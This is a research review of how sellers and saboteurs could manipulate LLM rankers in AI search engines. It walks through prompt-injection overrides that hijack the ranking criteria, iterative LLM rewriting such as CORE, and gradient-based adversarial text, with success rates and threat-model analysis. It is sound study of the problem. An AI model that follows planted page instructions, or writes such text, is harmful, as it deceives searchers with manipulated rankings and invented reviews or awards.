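# Realistic Threat Models for Manipulating Language-Model Rankers in AI Search

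## How AI search ranks pages, and what an outside party can change

AI search engines answer questions in prose and link to the web pages the answer is based on. ChatGPT's web search, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity all work this way. For each question, a fast search picks a short list of pages, a ranking step orders them, and a language model writes the answer from the pages near the top.

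Website owners have tried to influence the order of search results for about as long as search engines have existed. This is called search engine optimisation (SEO), and a newer branch, generative engine optimisation (GEO), targets AI-written answers. Much of this work consists of writing clearer pages. Black-hat SEO breaks the search engine's rules, for instance by cloaking, which means serving one page to the engine's crawler and another to human visitors. Language models have made another method possible, called prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the text of web pages as one stream of words, so a sentence planted in a page can act as an instruction. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the success rate of the strongest published attacks at around 80%. How closely a real seller could match that rate depends on what the experimenters allowed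 their attacker to know and change.

### One query from start to finish

If a shopper types "wireless earbuds for running" into an AI search engine, the engine will probably reword the query before searching, a step called query rewriting. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) submitted the same 80 questions to ChatGPT's website 20 times each for two of its model settings, and read the searches from the data stream that the site sends to the browser. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant had replaced the user's wording in every run whose searches were visible. Eight of the ten AI search products that Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* clearly rewrite queries. Google uses the term "query fan-out" for issuing several related searches at once.

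The rewritten queries follow some regular patterns. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about American home internet service to a small ChatGPT model, GPT-5.4 nano, through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which returns the searches as well as the answer. The model split each question into about four keyword-style queries. It kept 43% of the question's words, added the current year to 23% of its queries, and added a brand the user had not named to 28%. Following this pattern, the earbuds question might become "best running earbuds 2026", "sweatproof wireless earbuds secure fit" and a query naming a famous manufacturer.

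Each rewritten query then goes to first-stage retrieval, which must use little compute per document because it searches the entire index. It has two main designs.

BM25 scores a page by the words it shares with the query. For each query word it adds

IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg))

where f is the number of times the word occurs on the page, L is the page's length and Lavg the average length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words and close to zero for words that nearly every page contains. The constants k and b are usually set near 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, a page of average length that has "earbuds" on it once collects 1.0 times the word's IDF. Two mentions bring 1.38 and ten bring 1.96, and no amount of repetition gets past 2.2. Length counts against a page: one mention on a page twice the average length brings only 0.71.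 A long planted passage that lacks the query's words therefore lowers the page's BM25 score.

Dense retrieval matches pages to queries by meaning. A neural network called an encoder turns each page into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers or more), which the system stores in advance. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the pages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A page about "sweatproof earphones for joggers" can score well for the shopper's question although the two share only the word "for". Planted text also affects dense retrieval, because one vector represents all the text it encodes, and off-topic sentences pull it away from the query. Systems that split long pages into passages and encode each separately limit this effect to the passage containing the planted text.

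OpenAI does not publish which design ChatGPT uses. Chen and Koudas compared ChatGPT's ranked lists with both kinds of score and found weak correlations, 0.20 with similarity of meaning and 0.08 with BM25. They conclude that the order reflects signals they could not observe.

The pages that remain form the candidate set. In the systems considered by most attack studies, a language model, called the LLM ranker, then reorders these pages by relevance. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways of asking the model to rank them.

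- Pointwise: the model sees the query and one page, and predicts a relevance score. Ten candidates need ten calls. The method often requires the model's internal probabilities, which providers of closed models may not release.
- Pairwise: the model sees two pages and picks the better one. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, or 90 if each pair appears in both orders, so the cost grows quickly.
- Listwise: the model sees the whole list and writes out a new order, in one call if everything fits.
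- Setwise: the model sees a small set and picks the single best page. With sets of four, three calls find the best of ten, because the winner of each round meets three new pages in the next. Repeating the procedure fills the lower places.

A pointwise ranker reads each page alone. The other three methods put a page in the same prompt as its rivals, so an instruction that an attacker plants in one page can interfere with the comparison between them. The group left pointwise ranking out of its experiments for this reason.

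The last stage is the generator, the model that writes the answer from the top-ranked pages. A page's position still affects whether the generator cites it. In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first in its own lists and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. Part of that gap is unrelated to quality. When they shuffled the same eight sources, the model cited a given source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last, while Google's small Gemini model showed no such effect.

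The table uses published measurements to give a fair idea of the numbers at each stage. The first two columns come from Jiang and colleagues, the third from Chen and Koudas, and the last from the laboratory pipeline in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, which searches a collection of Amazon products.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant, website | GPT-5.4 Thinking, website | GPT-5.4 nano, API | Laboratory pipeline |
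|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per question | 1.5 | 11.8 | about 4 | 1 |
| Pages retrieved | 23 | 74 | 26 | 10 |
| Pages passed to the generator | not visible | not visible | not visible | 5 |
| Pages cited, or products named | 6.5 | 7.8 | 3 | 3 |

For the earbuds question, two to four searches, about 25 candidates and three to six links would be normal. These counts are rough, because Jiang and colleagues include supporting pages attached to a cited source, even when the user does not see them separately, and their Thinking column uses a different, smaller set of questions. The product and the API also behave differently. On mental-health questions, *Sources of Truth* (2026) counted 22.0 citations per response from the ChatGPT product and 3.8 from GPT-5.4 mini through the API, where the model searched the web in only half of its requests.

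The laboratory column also includes an LLM ranker, and nobody outside the companies can confirm that commercial engines use one. The API gave Chen and Koudas a ranked list but did not show how the list was ranked. It is reasonable to guess that commercial engines use an LLM ranker, but results about LLM rankers apply to them only to the extent that the guess is right.

### Scoring a ranking and scoring an attack

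Studies of ranking attacks rely on two measures. The older one is nDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Assessors give every page a relevance grade g, for instance from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect match). The score is then

DCG@10 = sum over positions i = 1 to 10 of (2^g(i) − 1) / log2(i + 1)

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / IDCG@10

where g(i) is the grade of the page at position i, and IDCG@10 is the DCG@10 of the best possible order. Some implementations use the grade itself in place of 2^g − 1. If only one page in the collection is relevant, nDCG@10 is 1 when that page comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.5 when it comes third, and 0 when it drops to eleventh.

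Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacked page reaches the position that the study counts as success, and that position varies between studies. The ranker study by Yin and colleagues counts a success when the model picks the altered page as the most relevant or puts it at the top of the list, and it excludes trials without a valid model output. Their pipeline study counts a success when the product's title appears anywhere among three recommendations. Rates from studies with different rules are not directly comparable.

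The measures can also diverge within a single experiment, because nDCG@10 tracks the searcher's loss while attack success rate tracks the attacker's gain. If a seller's earbuds already match the query well, moving them from fourth to first is a complete success for the seller but barely hurts the shopper. To get a clear drop in nDCG@10, the ranker study planted text in every non-relevant candidate at once. That is a sensible stress test for a ranker, but a real attacker could do it only by controlling all the weak pages that compete for a query.

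### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford. Five parts are enough for ranking manipulation.

Attackers' goals vary. In Chen and colleagues' model, the attacker wants the engine to link to a site the attacker controls. Other attackers want a product named first or among the first three, and a saboteur may only want the ranking to get worse. Knowledge covers the query, the rival pages and the system itself. Capability covers what the attacker can edit, which in Chen and colleagues' model is several websites whose content and structure the attacker fully controls. Budget includes money, computing time, the number of trial queries and the weeks spent waiting for a crawler to return. Risk is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the consequences. Google tells website owners that making separate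 pages for every variation of a search, including fan-out queries, violates its spam policy if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

Chen and colleagues specify the attacker's goal and capability, but not the budget or risk. A laboratory study can easily leave these out, because the experimenter owns the index and nobody can ban the attacker from it.

In their assumptions about what the attacker knows, studies differ most on access to the target system, which they describe as white-box, black-box or grey-box. White-box access means complete knowledge of the system, including the model's weights. Black-box access means that the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, and studies use the term loosely. The attacker may know which retriever the system runs, or may see scores or the candidate set, without having the weights.

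Yin and colleagues sort the attacks they test by the access each one needs. Gradient-based attacks need white-box access because they use the model's weights to search for tokens that raise a page's rank. The ones in their study ran for 600 to 2,000 steps per target. LLM-driven rewriting needs only black-box access. A second language model repeatedly revises the page text based on the target system's responses, for up to five rounds in two of the attacks. An instruction override, which is fixed text that tells the model to abandon or redefine its ranking task, needs no access.

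Even a black-box attacker has a lot of access in the laboratory, where each new draft goes straight to the model and the response comes back within seconds. On the open web, a new draft has no effect until the engine fetches the page again, and even then the attacker gets a response only if the engine retrieves the page for a query.

### A seller with one page

A small company that makes running earbuds and owns one product page can change that page's title, text, headings, images and links at any time. It cannot change the shopper's question, the rewritten queries, the ranker's instructions or anyone else's page. Most importantly, it does not know which other pages will be in the candidate set, or whether its own will be included.

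A company of this size also gets little help from the model's memory. Chen and Koudas repeated their analysis on small vendors of business software. Without web search, the model behind ChatGPT named those vendors for 2–16% of the questions, compared with 61–72% for the large internet providers in the main dataset. It included brand names in 3% of its searches in the small market and 28% in the large one. So the seller depends on retrieval. All 22,315 URLs that ChatGPT cited in the main replay had first appeared in its own search results.

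The seller still has some influence through its page text. Among pages of the same website, those whose titles matched users' questions better had 14% more citations per standard deviation of match, and those with a better-matching paragraph had 15% more. These are associations, and they are small compared with the effect of retrieval. How often and how high ChatGPT's searches returned a page explained 32% of the variation in citations within a website, while all the page properties together explained 2.8%. The seller can improve the match between its page and a query, but the outcome depends far more on a search engine that it cannot inspect.

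The seller can run its own searches on Google and Bing, and it can put the earbuds question to any AI search engine and note which pages the answer cites. If it verifies its site with Microsoft, it can also use a dashboard that Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* describes. The dashboard shows citation counts for each page and a sample of the phrases the AI searched for, but not a page's placement in the answer. Microsoft has added the site's share of all citations for a given search phrase, but does not show competitors' domains, according to its *New AI Visibility Insights in Bing Webmaster Tools*. Google began to report impressions in AI Overviews and AI Mode in June 2026, according to its *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance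 Report Expands To More* (2026) noted that those reports had no click or query data as of August. OpenAI shares such figures for ChatGPT only with publishers that license content to it, according to the trade site Practical Ecommerce.

An outside party cannot see the searches behind a particular shopper's answer, the pages those searches returned, their order, the ranker's instructions or the model that follows them. Public search results are a poor substitute. In Chen and Koudas's replay, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same rewritten queries, although about half came from websites that did appear there.

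A seller with some technical skill can pay for the API and, as Chen and Koudas did, get the searches and source lists for its own test questions. These lists are only a sample, because the results vary between runs. Over 20 runs of the same question, 44.5% of the URLs that GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved appeared in only one run, and 7.7% appeared in 14 or more. When Jiang and colleagues pooled Google's results with every source the API returned, they recovered 26.2% of the pages that ChatGPT's website cited under that setting, and 48.7% of the hostnames. A seller might therefore learn which websites it usually competes with, but it would not learn which pages appear beside its own when a shopper asks.

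Many published attacks rely on easier starting conditions. The page is already in the candidate set, the attacker knows the other candidates, or the experimenter plants text in every weak candidate. A realistic threat model depends on which of these assumptions hold for a seller who has one page and only a partial view of the system.

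## Experiments that test the ranker alone

Many published attacks on LLM rankers were tested without a search engine. The experimenter picks a query, collects a short list of passages or product descriptions, edits one of them and asks a model to rank the list. This is a frozen-context test, because the edited text stays on the list however it is changed. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they separate the ranker's weaknesses from those of retrieval.

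### The frozen-context objective

The attacks share one objective. Let q be the query, C the candidate set, t the target page in C, and t′ the same page after the attacker's edit. The attacker looks for the edit that maximises

P(t′ ranks first | q, C with t′ in place of t)

The query and the rival pages stay as they are. On the open web, the chance of ranking first has a second factor:

P(t′ ranks first) = P(engine retrieves t′) × P(t′ ranks first | engine retrieves t′)

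A frozen-context test assumes that the page is always retrieved and measures only where the ranker places it. Suppose an edit puts the earbuds page first in 80% of the lists that include it, but the engine retrieves the page for only 30% of relevant searches. The page then comes first in 24% of all relevant searches. The edit can also change the retrieval rate, because planted words affect the page's BM25 score and its vector, and only an end-to-end test measures that change.

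Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, explicitly assume that the search finds the target product, because the vendor controls only the product's page. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, treat separating ranking from retrieval as an advantage, since it lets them study the ranking model on its own.

An attacker who wants to improve an edit step by step needs a measure of progress, and the rank itself is a poor one because it often doesn't move for many steps. Several studies therefore minimise a loss

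L = −log p(z | q, C with t′ in place of t)

where z is the answer the attacker wants, for instance a list that opens with the target's name. If the model gives that answer a probability of 1%, L is 4.6. At 50% it is 0.69 and at 90% it is 0.11. The loss falls while the attack is still failing, so it shows which changes help. Computing it requires the model's probabilities, which someone using a search engine never sees.

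### Three ways to find the edit

An instruction override uses fixed text, with no search for effective wording. Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, wrote two such texts, each built around an unusual marker string that goes into the target passage. Decision objective hijacking tells the model to stop judging relevance and report which passage contains the marker. Decision criteria hijacking keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that the passage with the marker counts as the most relevant. The group classes objective hijacking as grey-box because it has to match the form of the ranker's answer, such as a choice between two lettered passages. They class criteria hijacking, which works with any ranking method, as black-box. They attribute the effect to the model failing to separate a passage's content from instructions and failing to keep to its original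 instructions when new ones conflict with them.

LLM-driven rewriting uses trial and error. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CORE, whose main form works as follows.

1. A generator model receives the query, the candidate list and the order the attacker wants, and drafts a rationale for that order from a shopper's point of view.
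2. CORE appends the draft to the target's description and runs the ranking model on the whole list.
3. An optimiser model compares the resulting order with the wanted one. If a similarity score is below 0.7, it revises the draft, and the loop returns to step 2 until the score passes or the budget runs out.

The draft can take the form of an argument or of a customer review in the past tense.

Kumar and Lakkaraju used Greedy Coordinate Gradient for their gradient-based search, an algorithm that researchers typically use to get past a chatbot's safety training. It starts from a row of dummy tokens (the word fragments that models process), uses the gradient of the loss L to estimate which replacements would lower it, swaps one in, and repeats. They ran it for 2,000 iterations. The resulting text is usually gibberish.

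StealthRank tries to produce readable text instead. It minimises a weighted sum,

E = 50 × E_rank + 1 × E_fluency + 5 × E_words

where E_rank is the loss L, E_fluency penalises text that the language model finds improbable, and E_words penalises giveaway words such as "recommend" or "top choice". The search follows the gradient of E and adds a little random noise, which shrinks over 2,000 steps, so that it doesn't get stuck early.

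Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, write the text one token at a time in a method called RAF. The weight on readability changes with each token:

w = β × (Hmax − H) / Hmax

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which measures the uncertainty of that prediction, and Hmax is the largest possible entropy. When one next word is much more likely than the others, w is large and the text follows normal usage. When many words would fit, the choice depends mainly on the ranking goal. In lists of ten products, RAF brought the target to an average rank of 3.69. The average was 5.01 without the readability goal and 5.81 without the ranking goal. The expected rank without any attack is 5.5, so readable extra text alone did not improve the target's rank.

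### Four passages and one planted instruction

Qian and colleagues ran their main tests on data from TREC, an evaluation campaign organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks include web passages that human assessors graded from 0 to 3 for each query. The researchers grouped passages with different grades into pairs and sets of four, had the model rank them, planted the text in a weaker passage, and had the model rank them again. They ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model, ranking method and attack. The table shows how often criteria hijacking moved the altered passage to the top on the 2019 data.

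| Ranker | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 69% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.95% | 99.90% | 99.95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 99.98% | 99.88% |

For Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, one fixed text succeeded more than 99% of the time with all three methods. The low figures for small models don't mean that small models are safe. Qwen3-1.7B resisted criteria hijacking in pairwise ranking, but objective hijacking fooled it in 99.8% of pairs. The model plausibly did not follow the more abstract request to redefine relevance but easily followed the request to find a marker.

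A success rate measured on four passages can also overstate the chance of ranking first in a longer list. When a setwise ranker looks for the best of ten pages in sets of four, a planted page in the first set has to win three comparisons in a row. If the comparisons are independent, Qwen3-8B's 62% success rate falls to 24%. A 99.9% rate falls only to 99.7%, so the correction matters mainly for weaker attacks and smaller models.

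In an appendix, Qian and colleagues report a test much closer to the seller's situation. They took ten queries based on trending topics, such as "iphone 16" and "weather tomorrow", and retrieved Google's top ten pages for each. A Llama-3 model ranked the ten pages by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers then added their text to the end of the last-ranked page. They repeated this with eleven wordings of the ranker's instructions. Out of a possible nine places, the page climbed between 2.1 and 4.7 on average with Llama-3-8B, depending on the wording, and between 0.75 and 2.25 with Llama-3-70B. Even the best average for the larger model leaves the page around eighth, too low for a generator that reads only the first five.

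The spread across queries was roughly as large as the averages themselves, so ten queries can't support a precise estimate. The averages for Llama-3-70B are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests they cover eight queries, not ten. Still, the gap between a near-certain win on four passages and a climb of one or two places among ten web pages is too large to be noise alone. Qian and colleagues call the larger model more robust here but don't explain the contrast with their main result, where larger models were more vulnerable. Text length is one likely cause. The TREC passages average 56 words, while the Google test used raw web pages, in which a short planted instruction is a much smaller part of the input.

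### Repeating the experiment

In a February 2026 study, Yin and colleagues reran these tests with the original code and added models, datasets and a retrieval stage. The basic result held, and their success rates for pairwise and setwise ranking differed from the originals by less than six percentage points on average. Listwise results varied more, partly because the original text for objective hijacking contained an error that led to invalid answers. Yin's group corrected the error after contacting Qian and colleagues, and left that configuration out of their further analyses.

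Larger models were generally more vulnerable, but not always. In Google's Gemma-3 family, attack success rates rose fairly steadily with size. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, objective hijacking succeeded most often against the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, working in 99.9% of pairs. Criteria hijacking succeeded against that model in 75% of pairs, compared with 3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

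The clearest exception was Flan-T5, an older Google model with an encoder-decoder design. Most chat models are decoder-only, meaning that they read text from left to right and continue it. An encoder-decoder model first reads the entire input in both directions, then writes its answer with a separate component. Averaged over pairwise and setwise tests, the attacks succeeded 3.2% and 3.3% of the time on the two Flan-T5 models, compared with 56% on a Qwen3 model similar in size to the larger one. Yin and colleagues suggest that two-way reading weakens the effect of instructions near the end of the input, and that Flan-T5's training, which involved filling in missing spans of text, may have taught it to notice text that doesn't fit. They did not test either explanation. Flan-T5 gave no valid listwise answers, with or without an attack, so the finding covers only two of the three methods. The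 larger Flan-T5 model has three billion parameters, and the tests don't show how a much larger encoder-decoder model would behave.

Attacks also seem to succeed more often on shorter texts. Success rates were higher on DBpedia, whose entity descriptions average 50 words, than on the other datasets. They were lower on a collection of arguments averaging 292 words than on biomedical texts averaging 161. This fits the weak result on Google pages, but the collections also differ in their grading scales, and one collection with binary grades did not follow the pattern.

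### Planting text in every weak candidate

The largest effects come from a different test, in which Qian and colleagues took the top 100 retrieved passages for each TREC query and planted their text in every passage that assessors had graded 0. With Llama-3-70B, nDCG@10 fell from 0.743 to 0.074 on the 2019 data and from 0.698 to 0.019 on the 2020 data. In the test on a single Google page, the same model moved the page by about one or two places.

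Yin and colleagues rebuilt this test in full because the original description left out details such as the ranking method. BM25 retrieved 1,000 passages per query, and the LLM ranker reordered the top 100 setwise, in sets of four. The researchers inserted the attack text at either the start or the end of each candidate with grade 0. The table gives nDCG@10 on the 2019 data, where BM25 alone scored 0.506.

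| Ranker | No attack | Objective hijacking, end | Objective hijacking, start | Criteria hijacking, end | Criteria hijacking, start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.311 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.152 | 0.299 | 0.197 | 0.376 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.172 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

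Averaged over all fifteen models and both attacks, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.295. The attacked decoder-only rankers in the table did worse than BM25. Flan-T5's score did not fall, but on clean text it was slightly lower than those of the best decoder-only models. Attack text did more damage at the end of a passage than at the start for 14 of the 15 models, by 0.11 on average. Qian and colleagues had called the attack insensitive to position, based on a smaller test. Position would matter to an attacker with a long page, because a ranker that reads only the beginning of each page never reaches text at the end.

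How much of the collapse could a single page cause? Suppose the ten pages at the top of a list are all equally relevant, so that nDCG@10 is 1. The relevance grades then cancel out, and only the position weights 1 / log2(i + 1) remain. From first to tenth place these are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39, 0.36, 0.33, 0.32, 0.30 and 0.29, which add up to 4.54. An irrelevant page that takes first place pushes every other page down by one and the last of the ten out of the list. The remaining nine pages earn 3.54, and

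nDCG@10 = 3.54 / 4.54 = 0.78

With more planted pages at the top, the score falls as follows.

| Planted pages at the top | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0 |

The loss from one planted page varies from list to list. If the other pages keep their order, the loss is at most 0.40, which occurs when a list has two equally relevant pages, one in first place and the other in tenth. Llama-3-70B's average loss of 0.67 on the 2019 data is therefore only possible if many planted pages reach the top ten together.

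To reproduce that loss, an outside party would need to insert text into dozens of pages per query, and those pages generally belong to different owners. An earbud seller controls one of them. Someone who runs a network of websites controls more, but still has to get all of those pages into the same candidate set. A hacker could break into other people's sites, but that takes much more effort and carries much more legal risk than editing one's own page.

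The attacker would also need the retrieved list, which Qian et al. and Yin et al. could read from their own retriever but a seller cannot. Finally, the experiment relied on the assessors' grades to choose which passages to edit, and no such grades exist for an ordinary query on the open web. A saboteur might guess which pages are weak, but a seller has no reason to, because it wants the text in its own page however relevant that page is.

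Yin and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they describe knowledge of the non-relevant candidates and the ability to edit all of them as "conditions that are often unlikely to occur in practice". They call for future work on attackers who want to damage a ranking under achievable conditions, and on site owners who want to raise a particular page's rank.

The experiment is still useful as a stress test for anyone who runs a ranker. Every model receives the same text in the same places, and the results differ enough to guide a choice of model, as Flan-T5's row in the table shows. The experiment also approximates a web where planted instructions are common. If many site owners independently copied the same text into their pages, it could fill a candidate set even if each owner controlled only one page. How likely that is depends on how much each owner gains from the text.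 The experiment can't measure this because all the planted passages carry the same instruction and nDCG@10 treats them as equally irrelevant, so the score is the same whichever of them ranks first.

Here too, attack success rate and the loss in nDCG@10 did not rise together. Attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia than on the 2019 TREC data, but they lowered nDCG@10 less on DBpedia.

### Four attacks on product rankings

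The best-known attacks on product recommendations try to move one item up the ranking, as a seller would want. Each changes only that item's text, which is more realistic than planting text in every weak candidate. But they also require the attacker to have certain knowledge of the ranker and the list. The table gives the results as each group first reported them.

| Attack | Kind | Access assumed | Test | Original claim |
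|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic text sequence (Kumar and Lakkaraju) | Gradient-based | Model weights, the query, the full product list | Ten fictitious coffee machines, ranked by Llama-2 | A machine that the model almost never recommended became its top choice in most runs |
| StealthRank (Tang and colleagues) | Gradient-based | Model weights, the query, the full product list | Lists of 8 or 10 products, four open models with 7–8 billion parameters | Average rank between 1.5 and 2.5 |
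| RAF (Xing and colleagues) | Gradient-based | Weights of the target model or of an open stand-in, the query, the full product list | Lists of 10 products in random order, four open models with 7–8 billion parameters | Average rank between 2.4 and 5.3, against 5.5 without an attack |
| CORE (Jin and colleagues) | LLM-driven rewriting, with a gradient-based variant on a stand-in model | The query, the full product list, repeated answers from the target model for that list | Last of ten Amazon results, four closed models | Top five in 91.4% of trials, top three in 86.6%, first in 80.3% |

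In Kumar and Lakkaraju's experiment, the user asks for an affordable coffee machine, and the target costs $199. After 100 steps of optimising the attack text, the target became the top recommendation. That result depended on the order of the products in the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the list, the same text improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of runs and changed nothing in most of the others. For an $89 machine that usually came second, text tuned to one fixed order lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the list during optimisation made the text much more robust. If a frozen-context test fixes the order of the products as well as the pages, an attack tuned on it may therefore work only for that order.

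Xing and colleagues retested the two earlier gradient-based attacks on three product categories and four models. They shuffled every list, gave all methods the same tuning budget and capped the planted text at 30 tokens. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method produced average ranks between 5.6 and 6.9, worse in every case than the 5.5 expected without any attack. StealthRank's average ranks ranged from 4.3 to 7.3 and were worse than 5.5 in seven of twelve cases. Tang and colleagues had reported an average rank of 1.46 for StealthRank on Llama-3.1-8B with the same dataset. In the retest, its averages on that model were 5.2, 6.7 and 7.3 for the three categories.

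The reason for a gap of this size is unclear. Xing and colleagues say that the original evaluations always put the target last, while Tang and colleagues describe placing it at a random position. The length cap and tuning budget may also have contributed. Groups that propose a new method have an incentive to present older ones as weak, though this retest did not come from a rival laboratory, since Xiyang Hu is an author of both papers. Average ranks from a frozen list evidently depend on details of the set-up that a reader can easily miss.

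All three gradient-based methods also need access to the model's weights. Commercial engines keep theirs secret, so an attacker would have to tune the text on an open model and hope that it carries over. Kumar and Lakkaraju pointed to earlier research in which such texts did transfer to GPT-4, though for a different purpose. Xing and colleagues tested transfer for ranking, using camera listings. Text tuned on Llama-3.1-8B worked about as well on three other open models, where RAF's average rank was between 3.3 and 3.9. On OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a much larger closed model, RAF averaged 5.76 and StealthRank 5.95. The group interprets this as partial effectiveness and describes attacks on closed rankers as an open problem, but both averages are worse than its own baseline of 5.5, so neither method had any benefit left.

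CORE was designed for closed models and has the strongest results of the four. Jin and colleagues assembled 200 products in each of 15 categories, queried Amazon's search for each product and kept the ten results. They always tried to promote the item in last place. Without any edit, that item never made the top five with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 or Grok 3, because the models largely kept the order they were given. With the best of CORE's text styles, it came first in 80.3% of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to arguments, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 responded more to imitation reviews, so an attacker who doesn't know which model an engine uses would succeed less often.

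CORE needs the candidate set but not the model's weights. The experimenters collected the Amazon results and passed them to the models through APIs, so no model searched during the test. The generator received the rivals' descriptions when it wrote the case for the target, and the experimenters put each new draft back into the same list of ten. A seller could imitate this at modest cost by copying likely competitors' descriptions into a prompt and calling one of the models, but it would be tuning its text to a guess at the list and the ranker's instructions.

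A seller who used such text would also be making claims to shoppers. CORE's review style describes the experience of an invented customer. One of RAF's optimised texts, for the novel *The Lost Expedition*, credited the book with a Pulitzer Prize. Neither method checks whether its text is true.

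## Experiments that run the whole pipeline

An end-to-end test edits the page in the collection, rebuilds the index and runs the search again. If the edit makes the page harder to find, that counts against the attack, which it wouldn't in a frozen-context test. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin et al., May 2026) runs six attacks, including CORE, RAF, StealthRank and the strategic text sequence, through a complete search pipeline. The paper concludes that frozen-context tests substantially overstate the attacks' success. Its figures support this for some attacks but show no drop in success for others.

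### The test pipeline

The three-step pipeline uses data from ESCI, a public Amazon dataset of shopping queries. Annotators labelled each product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Yin's group kept the 1,294 queries with at least 40 labelled products, then drew 200 for BM25 and 200 for dense retrieval, with 55 queries in both sets. Each product's text is its title and bullet points.

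1. The retriever returns ten products, using either BM25 or a dense encoder called bge-large-en-v1.5.
2. Qwen3-8B reads the ten products and writes out a new order.
3. The same model reads the first five products in that order and recommends three.

With no attack, the ranking step raised nDCG@5, the same quality score computed over five results, from 0.61 to 0.68 for BM25 and from 0.68 to 0.72 for dense retrieval. The paper is inconsistent about how many products the ranker reads. The main text gives the number as ten, but an appendix describes a ranker that reorders the retriever's top 40 and keeps ten.

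The group first ran the pipeline without an attack and picked as targets the products that the ranker placed sixth and tenth out of ten. The generator sees only the top five, so any later recommendation of a target is due to the edit. With two retrievers, two starting ranks and 200 queries, each attack had 800 targets.

The instruction override was criteria hijacking, added to the end of the product text. CORE ran in both its styles, arguments and imitation reviews. In TAP, the second LLM-driven method, one model proposes several texts, the target system's responses determine each text's score, and the best drafts become the starting points for the next round, for up to five rounds. The three gradient-based attacks (the strategic text sequence, StealthRank and RAF) took 18 to 40 minutes of computing per query on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with roughly a minute for TAP or CORE.

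Yin's group ran every attack under two protocols. The frozen-context protocol puts the edited text into the saved list and runs the ranker and generator on it. The end-to-end protocol replaces the product in the collection, rebuilds the index and repeats all three steps. Three yes-or-no indicators track the edited product:

- Retrieval survival: the product is among the ten that the retriever returns.
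- Ranking exposure: the product is among the five that the ranker passes to the generator.
- Generation success: the product's title appears in the generator's answer, which recommends three products.

A product can't pass a stage without passing the one before it, so the chance of success is a product of three terms:

P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(passed on | retrieved) × P(recommended | passed on)

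The frozen-context protocol sets the first term to 1. It can also change the second term, because the edited text may appear in a different position in the ranker's prompt than it would after a real search.

### Results for products that started in tenth place

The table gives the end-to-end results for the rank-10 targets, averaged over the two retrievers. The last column shows the final success rate of the same attacks in the frozen-context test.

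| Attack | Retrieved | Passed to the generator | Recommended | Recommended, frozen context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 59% | 21% | 15% | 44% |
| CORE, arguments | 95% | 68% | 54% | 50% |
| CORE, reviews | 92% | 61% | 47% | 55% |
| TAP | 88% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| StealthRank | 77% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| RAF | 77% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Strategic text sequence | 71% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Average | 80% | 29% | 23% | 30% |

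About one in five edited products dropped out at retrieval, and those edited with the instruction override dropped out most often. With BM25, the retriever returned 101 of the 200 instruction-override products (50.5%), the ranker passed 31 to the generator (15.5%), and the generator recommended 24 (12.0%). In the frozen-context test, the ranker passed 130 to the generator, which recommended 82.

Retrieval explains only part of that drop. If the override had lost half its products at retrieval but then done as well as in the frozen test, its success rate would have been 0.505 × 41%, or about 21%. The remaining nine points were lost at the ranker, which forwarded 31% of the override products it received, compared with 65% in the frozen test.

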